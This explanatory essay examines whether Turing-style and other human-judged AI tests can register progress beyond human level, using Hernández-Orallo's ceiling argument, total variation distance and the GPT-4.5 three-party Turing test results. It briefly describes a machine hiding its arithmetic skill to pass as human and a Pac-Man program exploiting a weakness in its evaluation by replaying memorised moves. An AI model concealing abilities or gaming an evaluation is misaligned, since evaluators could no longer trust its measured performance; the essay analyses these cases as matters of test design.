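# Whether tests based on human judgement can measure progress beyond human level

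## Tests in which people set the standard

Some tests of artificial intelligence (AI) take people as their standard. The machine may have to imitate a person, a person may judge its work, or examiners may mark its answers against ones that people wrote. The best known of these tests is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing. In the Turing test, someone holds a typed conversation with a hidden machine and a hidden person, and then has to say which is which. Engineers also rely on human judgement when they ask listeners how natural a synthetic voice sounds, check an image classifier against labels that people have written, or let users vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

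Using human results as the standard causes little trouble until a machine does as well as people. Up to that point, a machine whose results are closer to human results is better, at least at the task being tested.

### The imitation game

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. He wrote that answering the question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd.

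At first, people play all three parts in the game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in a different room from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and questions both to work out which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly and may lie, for instance about the length of his hair. B tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although A can also claim to be the honest one. Both type their answers so that C can't identify them by their voices. Then a machine takes A's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as when a man played it.

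The test therefore compares two error rates. If a man in A's seat fools the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also fools the interrogator in 30 has done as well as the man, even though the interrogator still wins most of the games.

Later in the same paper Turing gave B's part to a man, and later writers dropped gender from the test altogether. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2020), describes the standard interpretation as one in which a human judge has to tell a computer posing as a human from an actual human. Experimenters call this the three-party test, and they call the two hidden players the human witness and the machine witness. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego release of May 2026, describes how researchers there ran it. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen,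 knew that exactly one of them was an AI, and chose between them after five minutes (fifteen in a repeat of the study). In a two-party version, the interrogator talks to a single witness and has nobody to compare it with.

In the three-party test, an interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine as the human about half the time, so a machine matches people at 50 per cent. Turing's forecast was more modest. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes, so the interrogator would pick the machine at least 30 per cent of the time. He did not call 30 per cent a pass mark.

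People disagree about whether Turing meant to propose a test. At a London meeting in October 2025 for the 75th anniversary of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon pointed out that the paper never mentions a "Turing Test" and contains seven different imitation games, as Communications of the ACM reported. The paper does use the word "test", however, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) lists the pages. The purpose of the game matters more here than the word. Turing considered the suggestion that one might try the experiment with a number of interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right. His short answer was that he wanted to know whether there are *imaginable* computers that would do well, not whether the machines of 1950 would. One convincing case would settle that question, so there is no need for a scale that ranks a machine that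 fools 60 interrogators in 100 above one that fools 50.

Turing also saw that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but does it very differently from a man. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily. On his own account, then, only a win is significant evidence about whether a machine thinks.

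One of Turing's sample dialogues shows the other side of this lopsidedness. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is too low by 100. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, so a machine that can do arithmetic faster and more accurately than a man should hide that ability.

### Voices, labels and votes

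In tests of synthetic speech, people judge voices, which Turing kept out of his game. Listeners hear short clips and rate each one, usually from 1 to 5, and the experimenters average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). They often include recordings of real speakers to measure how far the synthetic voice falls short of them.

In a labelled dataset, people attach the correct answer to each item before any program is tested. A program's accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the same answer. CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images for testing image recognition, works this way. Charts of progress on it usually show human performance as a horizontal line that the machines' scores approach and then cross.

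People can vote between two outputs without an answer key. A user types a request, receives two answers, often from two unnamed chatbots, and picks the better one. A system's win rate is the share of these contests it wins. Both answers may come from machines, but an experimenter can also enter a text written by a person.

People make two kinds of judgement in these tests. The interrogator in the imitation game makes a likeness judgement, a verdict on whether something is, or seems to be, human. The voter makes a quality judgement, a verdict on how good an output is or which of two is better. A listener who rates a voice for "naturalness" could be making either, depending on how they understand the word.

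### Ground truth, reference and parity

*Ground truth* is whatever a test treats as the correct answer when it scores a system. The *human reference* is the person, or the sample of human behaviour, with which the testers compare the system. The two are easy to confuse because both may come from people. In CIFAR-10, the labels are the ground truth, and the human reference is the expert or group of people whose accuracy on the same images produced the horizontal line on the chart. Their accuracy is below 100 per cent because they sometimes disagree with the labels. Hernández-Orallo points out that a machine can beat the average person here only because the average person makes mistakes on images that other people labelled. "Superhuman" here means better than a certain sample of people at agreeing with certain labellers, and the word has a definite meaning only if the measure and the people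 are specified.

Ground truth can also be independent of anyone's opinion. Hernández-Orallo notes that in brain cancer diagnosis, it is whether the patient develops cancer within a given period, say five years, regardless of what the experts predicted. In the three-party test, the experimenters know which witness is the machine, but the score still consists entirely of human verdicts, because the machine earns a point when the interrogator identifies the wrong witness.

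A system reaches *parity* when it scores the same as the human reference. The practical meaning of parity varies from test to test.

| Test | What people contribute | Human reference | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game of 1950 | The interrogator says which player is the man and which the woman | A man in A's seat | The interrogator errs as often with the machine as with the man |
| Three-party test | The interrogator picks the witness who seems human | The human witness | Interrogators pick the machine half the time |
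| Speech ratings | Listeners rate clips | Recordings of real speakers | The same MOS as the recordings |
| Labelled images | Labellers supply the answers | People who take the same test | The same accuracy as those people |
| Votes | Users pick the better of two outputs | A person's work, if the experimenter enters one | A 50 per cent win rate against that work |

A *ceiling* is a score or state past which a test cannot measure further improvement. Some ceilings are arithmetic, since no program can match more than 100 per cent of the labels. Others depend on what the score means. For example, a machine's win rate in the three-party test can rise from parity, at 50 per cent, to 100 per cent, but it is hard to say what further likeness to people the extra points would represent.

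A scale has a *direction* if "better" keeps a clear meaning on it beyond human level. Speed has a direction because an aeroplane beats a man in a race by a definite margin, and a faster aeroplane beats him by a larger one, even though, as Turing remarked, nobody would want to penalise the man for losing.

### Three roles for a person in a test

In the three-party test, people serve as the model for imitation (the human witness) and as the judge (the interrogator). The interrogator is also an experimental subject, because the experimenters record whether he or she came away with a false belief. A win for the machine is evidence about the machine if the interrogator is a good judge, but largely evidence about the interrogator if he or she is easy to mislead. Hernández-Orallo allows that when an imitator fools a judge, the imitator may be good, the judge may be bad, or both.

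At the London meeting, the computer scientist Wendy Hall was inclined to attribute success in the Turing test to bad judges. She said Turing overestimated human intelligence "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". The speakers' favourite evidence was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that gave canned replies to key words. It fell well short of passing the Turing test, but some users asked for time alone with it to discuss their mental health.

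Experimenters can separate the three roles by keeping people as the model to be imitated while a machine does the judging. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, free conversation and estimating colours. They then ran 72,191 tests in which 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decided whether responses came from a human or a machine. In an earlier, smaller version of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), the human judges had some difficulty telling the responses apart, while simple machine-learning programs could "vastly outperform" them. The same response may therefore pass with one judge and fail with another, and AI responses may still differ from human ones even when human judges cannot tell them apart.

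A machine is not necessarily a better judge than a person, though. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of finished Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had taken no part in the conversations. GPT-4 was still judged more human than the real people in the transcripts.

People can also judge tests that do not involve imitating a human. When a program writes a caption for a photograph, someone has to look at both and decide whether the caption makes sense. The judge does not need a human caption for comparison, and the program's caption does not have to sound like a person's. Hernández-Orallo lists captioning among the tasks in which checking an answer takes real mental effort.

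Translation shows how people can set the standard through a text's effect on them, without serving as models for the translator or grading the result. On Hernández-Orallo's account, a translation from language A into language B is good if it has the same effect on native speakers of B as the original has on native speakers of A. A tester could look for that effect without asking anyone for an opinion, for instance by giving people a translated set of instructions and counting how many complete the job.

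### After parity

Whether a higher score still means a better system after parity depends on the test. In the three-party test, a machine that interrogators pick as the human three times out of four may resemble people more closely than one they pick half the time, or it may only be better at exploiting interrogators' habits. The score alone is not enough to tell which. When texts are judged by vote, a high win rate against human authors might reflect a real advance, since a text can be better than one a person wrote, or it might reflect the voters' taste. The doubt mostly disappears with the cancer diagnosis, because a system that predicts more of the actual cases, with no more false alarms, is a better predictor whether or not any doctor can match it. Hernández-Orallo places the Turing test and the synthesis of realistic human voices among the tasks with a ceiling at human level.

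Until recently this was mostly a question for philosophers, because no machine had reached parity in the three-party test. Then interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to play a human character, over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observed in November 2025 that the event "barely made the news". The study was formally published in 2026, and Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the result requires rethinking what the test measures. He argued that machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

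*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in the journal *Nature*, uses the same result to support the larger claim that it does. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, the commentary arranges the evidence in three ascending tiers: adequate conversation, which is the level of the Turing test; expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. It holds that current models have reached the first two. Its opening, which the news aggregator Briefly quotes, lists the 73 per cent alongside a finding that readers preferred literary texts by language models to texts by human experts, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first result is a judgement of likeness, the second is a judgement of quality, and the third rests on problems with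 right and wrong answers. Together they support a single conclusion about machine intelligence only if each kind of score is still meaningful at the level it has now reached.

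## The argument that a test of likeness has a ceiling

In "The Abyss Beyond Superhuman Performance", the third section of *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo asks what it means for a machine's score to rise above the line for human performance on a chart of progress. He answers that it depends on the task, and he sorts tasks into four categories by what happens beyond human level.

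### Four categories of task

In the *ceiling* category, human behaviour is the goal and nothing can go beyond it. Hernández-Orallo's examples are the Turing test and the generation of realistic human voices. Once nobody can tell a synthetic voice from a recording of a person by any means, a later voice generator can't do the task better.

In the *projectional* category, the scale continues past human level, so a machine can score higher than any person, but the size of the score has no meaning. His example is the video game Pac-Man.

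The *transitional* category contains tasks that testers can make harder. When programs catch up with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, testers can blur the photographs or add random noise to them, and the programs' scores spread out again. Even if no person could now recognise the object in a blurred photograph, the testers still know the right answer because they knew it beforehand. Hernández-Orallo thinks a ceiling really breaks only when people, or other systems, can devise problems that people cannot solve. He observes that researchers more often replace a test with a harder one once programs match people on it, as they did when they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

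Tasks in the *universal* category are defined without reference to human performance. His example is brain cancer diagnosis, where the ground truth is the patient's later health. Testers can work out what makes some cases harder than others and build a space with several dimensions, in which an AI system and any particular physician each have their own position and human level has no special place.

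He has since moved further from the single scale. In August 2026 he and six co-authors published *The next Turing tests* (Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues) in *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test*, a notice from a Cambridge University research centre, the article rejects the idea that AI progress is a single ladder to human-level or "superhuman" intelligence. It first proposes asking whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.

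The four categories describe tests rather than skills. Speaking belongs to the ceiling category if the test is whether a voice could be a real person's, but not if the test is how many words a listener catches in a noisy room.

### The Pac-Man ratio

The Pac-Man figures come from *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper by van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues. They trained a program to play the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, and it scored 999,990 points. The highest human score they found was 266,330, and the human baseline, which Hernández-Orallo treats as the score of an average player, was 15,693.

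*The Turing Ratio* (2003) proposed a measure for comparing people and programs up to and beyond human levels. One version of this "Turing ratio" divides a machine's score by a human's. The ratio is about 4 against the best human player. Hernández-Orallo calls it meaningless because the score scales of games are arbitrary.

The game's rewards support his point. A pellet is worth 10 points, a cherry 100 and a banana 5,000. If the designers had made the banana worth 50,000, the scores and the ratio would have changed even if everybody had played the same way. Two players with different styles might even have swapped ranks. A ratio of speeds doesn't have this problem, because an aeroplane that flies four times as far as another in an hour is four times as fast whether speed is measured in miles or kilometres per hour.

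The ratio also depends on which human score one picks, since it is about 4 against the record but about 64 against the baseline player. The program got its 999,990 points by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation. The game always started the same way, so van Seijen and colleagues let the program record successful sequences of moves and replay them when it met the same level again. Without this memory it scored 25,304, 1.6 times the human baseline but less than a tenth of the human record.

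The scale is also finite. The counter returns to zero at a million, so the highest possible score is 999,990, and two programs that both reach it get the same result even if one plays much better. Below that point, a higher score is better by the rules of the game, even though the unit is arbitrary. This differs from a test in the ceiling category, which cannot show improvement past human level.

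### Two causes of a ceiling

Hernández-Orallo puts a task in the ceiling category "either because the ground truth is human or the task measures humanity". Testers can do something about only one of these causes.

If a program that names the species of bird in a photograph is scored against labels written by people, it loses a point whenever it is right and the labellers were wrong. Its score therefore cannot show that it identifies birds better than they do. Hernández-Orallo mentions in a footnote that the labels could come from a DNA test instead. The same program would then get the point for the same photograph. The maximum score would still be 100 per cent, but the program would reach it by always being right about the birds rather than by always agreeing with the labellers.

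The Turing test cannot be repaired in this way, where the experimenters already know which witness is the machine. They could replace the interrogator with a more accurate instrument, but it would still measure how much the machine resembles a person. The human witness's behaviour is itself what the machine has to match, whereas the labellers were a fallible source of information about the birds. If the experimenters removed the human witness, they would no longer be comparing the machine with people, and it would be a different test.

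Hernández-Orallo would first replace the human judge with a machine that learns as it goes, while keeping the imitation. He would then remove the human reference wherever possible. He argues that only measures with neither a human judge nor a human reference can extend past human level without a ceiling. He thinks it absurd, for example, to aim for self-driving cars that drive like an average person when engineers can aim for fewer accidents and less pollution.

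Some tests have a ceiling for both reasons. When listeners rate how human a synthetic voice sounds, their ratings are the ground truth and humanness is the target. Replacing the listeners with an acoustic instrument would remove only the first reason.

### The argument step by step

Hernández-Orallo states his conclusion about the Turing test in a few lines. The reasoning behind it can be set out in five steps.

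1. A test of likeness scores a machine by how much its behaviour differs from that of the human reference. The smaller the difference, the better the score.
2. The difference is zero if the machine behaves as the reference does, and it cannot be less than zero.
3. No machine can therefore score better than one that behaves just as the reference does.
4. A machine that is better than the reference at something, and shows it, behaves differently from the reference.
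5. That machine therefore gets a worse score than a perfect imitator. If it hides its ability, it can at best get the same score.

No score on a test of likeness can therefore show that a machine is better than the reference, even if it is. The player in Turing's game that gets its sum wrong may be an excellent calculator, but the interrogator has no way to find out.

"Behaves as the reference does" has to mean matching the reference's pattern of replies, that is, which replies are possible and how often each occurs. It can't mean giving the same replies word for word, since a person who had the same conversation twice would not do that either. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about agents that act partly at random. If a tester puts one such agent in both seats, it may perform differently in each, but it is still the same agent. Probability theory has a standard measure of the difference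 between two patterns of replies, which allows the second and third steps to be stated mathematically.

### The best possible judge

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a judge receives a transcript from a person or from a machine. Let P(x) be the probability that a person produces the transcript x, and Q(x) the probability that the machine does. The best possible judge knows both probabilities for every transcript. He answers "person" if P(x) is larger, "machine" if Q(x) is larger, and either if they are equal. His chance of being right is half the sum, over all possible transcripts, of the larger of P(x) and Q(x).

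The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Over all transcripts the averages add up to 1, because the probabilities in P and in Q each add up to 1. This leaves

chance of being right = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

TV is the *total variation distance* between human and machine behaviour. It is 0 when the person and the machine are equally likely to produce each transcript, and 1 when no transcript could have come from both. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives the best judge's error rate as ½(1 − TV). Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) prove an equivalent formula in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* and call it a standard result. A judge can always be right only if the person and the machine can never produce the same transcript.

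Suppose, for example, that people make a typo in 30 per cent of their messages and a machine in 10 per cent, and that the messages do not otherwise differ. The gap is 0.2 for messages with a typo (0.3 against 0.1) and 0.2 for messages without one (0.7 against 0.9), so TV is half the sum of these gaps, or 0.2. By the formula, the best judge is right 60 per cent of the time.

Counting the cases gives the same answer. The best judge says "person" when he sees a typo and "machine" when he doesn't. He correctly identifies 30 per cent of the people's messages and 90 per cent of the machine's, an average of 60 per cent.

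An interrogator in the three-party test sees a message from each witness. In 27 per cent of games only the person makes a typo, and the interrogator chooses correctly. In 7 per cent only the machine makes one, and he chooses wrongly. In the other 66 per cent both or neither make one, and he has to guess, so he is again right in 60 per cent of games overall. A second transcript can help in more complicated cases, but not if P and Q are the same.

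The table shows what happens as the machine's typing changes while people stay at 30 per cent.

| Machine's typo rate | TV | Best judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 30% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0% | 0.30 | 65% |

When the machine and people make typos at the same rate, the judge can do no better than chance. In the other rows, a machine that makes typos in half its messages types worse than people do, and one that makes them in a tenth types better, but the best judge identifies both equally often. The machine that makes no typos is the easiest of the four to identify. The test measures only how far a machine is from people, so it cannot distinguish one that falls short of them from one that surpasses them.

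The best judge is right at least 50 per cent of the time. Interrogators who pick the machine as the human more than half the time, as they did with GPT-4.5, would be right more often if they reversed their verdicts.

### The same end point in adversarial training

*Generative adversarial networks* are trained by a method that works much like the imitation game and has the same ceiling. One program, the generator, produces imitations of real data such as photographs. A second program, the discriminator, receives real and generated examples and estimates the probability that each one is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which proposed the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that it labels more examples correctly and adjusting the generator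 so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the best discriminator for any given generator. If real data produce an example x with probability P(x) and the generator produces it with probability Q(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real is P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)). In the typo example, this is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 per cent, for a message with a typo, and 0.7 / 1.6, or about 44 per cent, for one without.

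They then proved that the generator does as well as possible against this discriminator if and only if Q is the same as P. The discriminator's estimate is then ½ for every example. Their proof measures difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than TV, but like TV it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

A generator trained on ordinary holiday photographs therefore does best when it produces ordinary holiday photographs, with the same mixture of good and bad as the originals. If it began to produce only beautifully composed ones, the best discriminator would detect the excess, and training would push the generator back towards the original mixture.

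The theorem describes an ideal case. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to the method, points out that the proof that training reaches this optimum does not apply to real neural networks, because engineers can adjust only a network's parameters, not the distribution directly. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) analyses games in which the discriminators come from a fixed class. It describes an approximate equilibrium in which a mixture of finitely many generators wins and the discriminator can do little better than answer ½ every time. An answer of ½ then means that discriminators of that class can't find a difference, but it doesn't by itself show that a stronger one would also fail.

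Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that if the generator trains too far ahead of the discriminator, it may turn many different inputs into the same output, so that its products lack the variety of the real data. They call this "the Helvetica scenario".

### Longer tests and better judges

One might object to the first step of the argument because real interrogators are much worse than the best possible judge and have only five minutes. If experimenters can always make the test harder, perhaps it belongs in the transitional category with the blurred photographs.

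Longer tests detect smaller differences. Suppose the judge in the typo example receives several messages from the same source, and typos occur independently in each message. The best judge is right 60 per cent of the time with one message, 79 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with fifty.

*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. The proof relies on counting how many passages in a long text belong to a set that the machine produces more often than people do. The chance of a misleading count shrinks exponentially as the text grows. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, concludes that strong detection is possible with enough samples as long as the two distributions differ, however slightly.

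If, for example, the machine made typos in 29 per cent of its messages and people in 30 per cent, the best judge would need nearly 30,000 messages to be right 97 per cent of the time. This assumes that the messages are independent. *Who Wrote This?* says more generally that a longer text may contain more evidence, but that proving this takes further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ as the evidence accumulates.

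A longer conversation can also reveal things that don't appear in a short one. A machine might match people perfectly for five minutes but contradict itself after an hour. To reach zero on the longer test, it would have to match people for the whole hour.

A better judge leaves the distance between machine and human behaviour unchanged but gets closer to the maximum accuracy that distance allows. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that a detector that reaches this limit exists for every machine distribution, although knowing this isn't enough to build it. Hernández-Orallo expects human judges to improve with training and practice up to a plateau, which he thinks machine judges can pass. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, simple machine judges outperformed people, which is evidence for his view.

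Hashimoto and colleagues explain one reason why people miss differences. A human judge knows roughly what people write but not what a particular program can write. If a program can produce only one sentence, but a perfectly good one, a judge who sees that sentence once has no reason to be suspicious, so the program does as well as a perfect imitator would. A judge who knew that the program always produces the same sentence would recognise it at once.

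They tested the idea on a program that wrote headlines for news stories. They took 100 of its headlines and 100 real ones and asked 20 online workers to rate how typical each one was. They then used a simple classifier to try to separate the two sets. One version used only the workers' ratings, and the other also used the probability that the program assigned to each headline.

With the program on its ordinary setting, the classifier was right about 71 per cent of the time from the ratings alone, and only slightly more often when it also had the program's probabilities. The researchers then changed the setting so that the program kept more strictly to its most likely words. This made its headlines more convincing to people, and the classifier's accuracy from the ratings alone fell to 54 per cent, close to chance. With the probabilities added, however, its accuracy was 87 per cent. The program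 now wrote typical headlines but almost never unusual ones such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office", so real headlines of that sort were easy to identify.

An experimental result near 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that a machine has reached the ceiling. In 2020 Hernández-Orallo cited a finding that people detected news articles written by the language model GPT-3 with only 52 per cent accuracy. If half the articles were GPT-3's, and ignoring sampling error, the formula gives a distance of at least 0.04. It gives no upper limit, because better judges might have been right far more often.

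Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, which can show that a machine imitates people poorly but not that it imitates them well. Turing considered the result informative only if the machine passed, but he was asking whether a machine thinks. The narrower question of whether it behaves exactly like a person is settled only when judges can reliably tell the two apart.

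The objection is right about practice. Much of what looks like a ceiling in experiments is only the limit of the judges, and harder tests can still separate machines when easy ones no longer do. But a program that recognises objects through heavier blur is getting better at seeing, and may far surpass people, whereas a longer Turing test only measures more strictly how closely a machine resembles people. If a machine ever behaved exactly as people do, every judge would be right half the time, however long the test lasted.

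### Imitating the most able person

In this argument, the ceiling is the level of the human reference, which so far has been people in general. Hernández-Orallo warns against representing humanity as a single point, since people differ enormously and are more like a cloud. Experimenters have to choose which people to use as the reference, and they could choose the most capable.

Even under the ordinary choice, where the human witnesses come from the whole population, a real person can be distinguishable from people in general. Suppose that half of all people make typos in 50 per cent of their messages and the other half in 10 per cent, which gives the 30 per cent of the earlier example. If one of the careful people takes the machine's place, the best judge, going by a single message, will tell that person from the witnesses 60 per cent of the time, as he did with the machine that made typos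 in 10 per cent of its messages. A perfect score requires the whole human mixture in the right proportions, which no individual has, however able.

Choosing a more able reference does raise the standard. If the reference is an expert typist who makes a typo in 2 per cent of messages, a machine has to type far better than the average person to match her. A program that behaved exactly like the best diagnostician in the world would be very valuable, and a test of likeness to that doctor could measure all the progress towards that level.

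The score still peaks when the machine matches the expert, though. A flawless machine and a machine with a 4 per cent error rate are both at a distance of 0.02 from the typist with a 2 per cent error rate, so the best judge identifies each of them 51 per cent of the time. A machine that is better than her and one that is worse therefore get the same result, just as they did when the reference was average.

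The reference need not be one person. Experimenters could combine the strongest chess player, the best translator and the most accurate typist into a composite standard above any individual. Hashimoto and colleagues allow their reference to be a group of experts, or not human. They call their method a "superhuman version" of the Turing test, partly because the reference could itself be superhuman. A tester could also keep replacing the reference, for instance by requiring each year's machine to match the previous year's best. Each replacement would raise the ceiling, but no test could measure progress beyond its own reference.

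The tester would also need a measure other than likeness to choose the replacements. Last year's best machine is a higher standard than an average person only if it is better at something, and likeness to people cannot show that, because the table of typing errors gives a better typist and a worse one the same score. The tester has to rank the candidates by a measure such as games won, errors made or cancers found, and can apply the same measure directly to the new machine, whether or not it resembles the reference.

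## What it means to be judged human more often than humans

In the three-party test, a machine that matches people wins 50 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent. If nothing can be more like people than people are, the extra 23 points must measure something other than likeness to people.

### The experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026) describe two studies of almost identical design in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which they first made public in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Games lasted up to five minutes, and interrogators explained their verdicts and said how confident they were. The two studies produced 1,023 usable games, with a median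 of eight messages each.

The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, and ELIZA. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The basic set told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The *persona* set also told it to play a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character after trying five prompts on seven models.

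| Machine witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passed if interrogators did no better than chance at finding the human. Interrogators who paid no attention would also do no better than chance, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators picked the person over ELIZA in 77 per cent of games, which shows that most of them were trying. LLaMa's pass with the undergraduates is weak evidence of parity, because it won 49 of 108 games, which is consistent with a true win rate from about 36 to 55 per cent. GPT-4.5's result is more informative, because interrogators who were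 guessing would not have picked it as the human in 73 per cent of games.

With the same persona, LLaMa's win rate was 20 percentage points higher on Prolific than among the undergraduates. Both the interrogators and the human witnesses differed between the two groups, so either could explain the gap. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with one another and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. The students also asked more logic and maths questions, but they did better than the Prolific workers with nearly every line of questioning.

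Few interrogators tested the witnesses' intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27 per cent), for instance a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23 per cent), and many had only a gut feeling.

### A win rate above 50 per cent

Suppose again that people make typos in 30 per cent of their messages, and that a machine makes them in 50 per cent. Each witness sends one message. The interrogator believes typos are a sign of humanity, so if only one witness makes a typo, he picks that witness as the human. If both or neither do, he guesses.

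Only the machine makes a typo in 35 per cent of games (0.5 × 0.7), and it wins those. Only the person makes one in 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3), and the machine loses those. The interrogator guesses in the other 50 per cent, and the machine wins half of them. It therefore wins 60 per cent of all games.

A machine that made typos as often as people do would win only 50 per cent of the time. The careless machine does better because it differs from people in the direction that the interrogator associates with humans. If it made a typo in every message, it would be even less like people but would win 85 per cent of the time. An interrogator who knew the true rates would instead pick the witness without a typo, and would be right 60 per cent of the time against the original machine.

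A win rate above 50 per cent therefore measures how well a machine fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Jones and Bergen say much the same about their own result, and add that a machine can gain by not fitting the interrogator's idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

A score reliably above parity is therefore evidence that the machine does *not* behave as people do. If it did, the interrogator could not tell the two apart, and even the most prejudiced rule would pick the machine as the human only half the time.

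Jones and Bergen acknowledge that GPT-4.5 might be said to have failed a test of indistinguishability, because interrogators judged it human more often than they did real people. They reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. If two people competed as witnesses, interrogators might find one person's manner more human than the other's, and a machine needs only to seem more human than most of the people it is compared with.

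The typo example supports them up to a point. If half the humans behind the average are again careless and make typos in 50 per cent of their messages, the machine types exactly like one of them, and any of them in its place would also win 60 per cent of the time. The machine's score alone cannot show whether it exaggerates human habits or copies one kind of person perfectly. Either way, the ten points above parity do not mean that it is more like people in general. GPT-4.5 was also told to play the same introvert in every game, while the human witnesses were many different people. Someone who read twenty of its conversations might well recognise the character.

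### Explanations for the 73 per cent

Interrogators in the experiment saw more than one message from each witness, about four in a conversation of eight. If the interrogator in the typo example counts the typos in four messages from each witness and picks whoever made more, the machine's win rate rises from 60 to 71 per cent. With five messages, it rises to 74 per cent. A single misleading habit can therefore produce a score like GPT-4.5's, even if the habit is not extreme.

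The persona probably changed many things about GPT-4.5's writing at once, and interrogators reacted to style in general, so typos may not have produced the result. The transcripts are public, so other researchers can count how often each witness made typos or used slang.

There is independent evidence that the cues people use can mislead them in this way. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports experiments in which readers could not tell short self-introductions written by people from those written by a language model, partly because they relied on cues that did not distinguish the two. By exploiting those cues, AI systems could produce texts that readers found "more human than human". The effect of the persona on GPT-4.5 fits this account, since it raised the win rate from 36 to 73 per cent by changing only the model's manner.

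The results for the two groups of witnesses are another hint that the win rate doesn't measure likeness to the human witness. The undergraduates were 21 years old on average and the Prolific workers 39. A machine playing a slangy 19-year-old was presumably more like the undergraduates, yet both models with the persona won more often against the Prolific workers.

A misleading cue does not explain everything, however. In a later, fifteen-minute version of the test, the median conversation had 22 messages, so about 11 came from each witness. With that many messages, an interrogator who kept counting typos would pick the careless machine 83 per cent of the time. LLaMa played in both versions with the same persona against people from Prolific, and its win rate fell from 65 to 56 per cent. The fall could be chance, but there was no sign of the predicted rise. Perhaps interrogators made up their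 minds early, or the extra messages also gave them better evidence.

The human witnesses may also have played badly. Nobody had told them what sort of person interrogators find convincing, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have equalled GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. An experiment could test this by giving both witnesses the same instructions. If the machine's lead then disappeared, the 73 per cent would reflect good advice on how to play.

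Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks cannot be the whole explanation. A model might fail for superficial reasons, they say, but to succeed it must appear more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The careless typist is a counterexample to this argument as it stands, since it wins 60 per cent of direct comparisons through one superficial habit. But the example assumes that the machine's messages are otherwise like a person's. ELIZA could not have won most of its games by adding typos, because its canned replies would still have shown that it was a machine. GPT-4.5 must first have avoided mistakes of that kind, which was a real achievement even if raising its win rate above 50 per cent was not.

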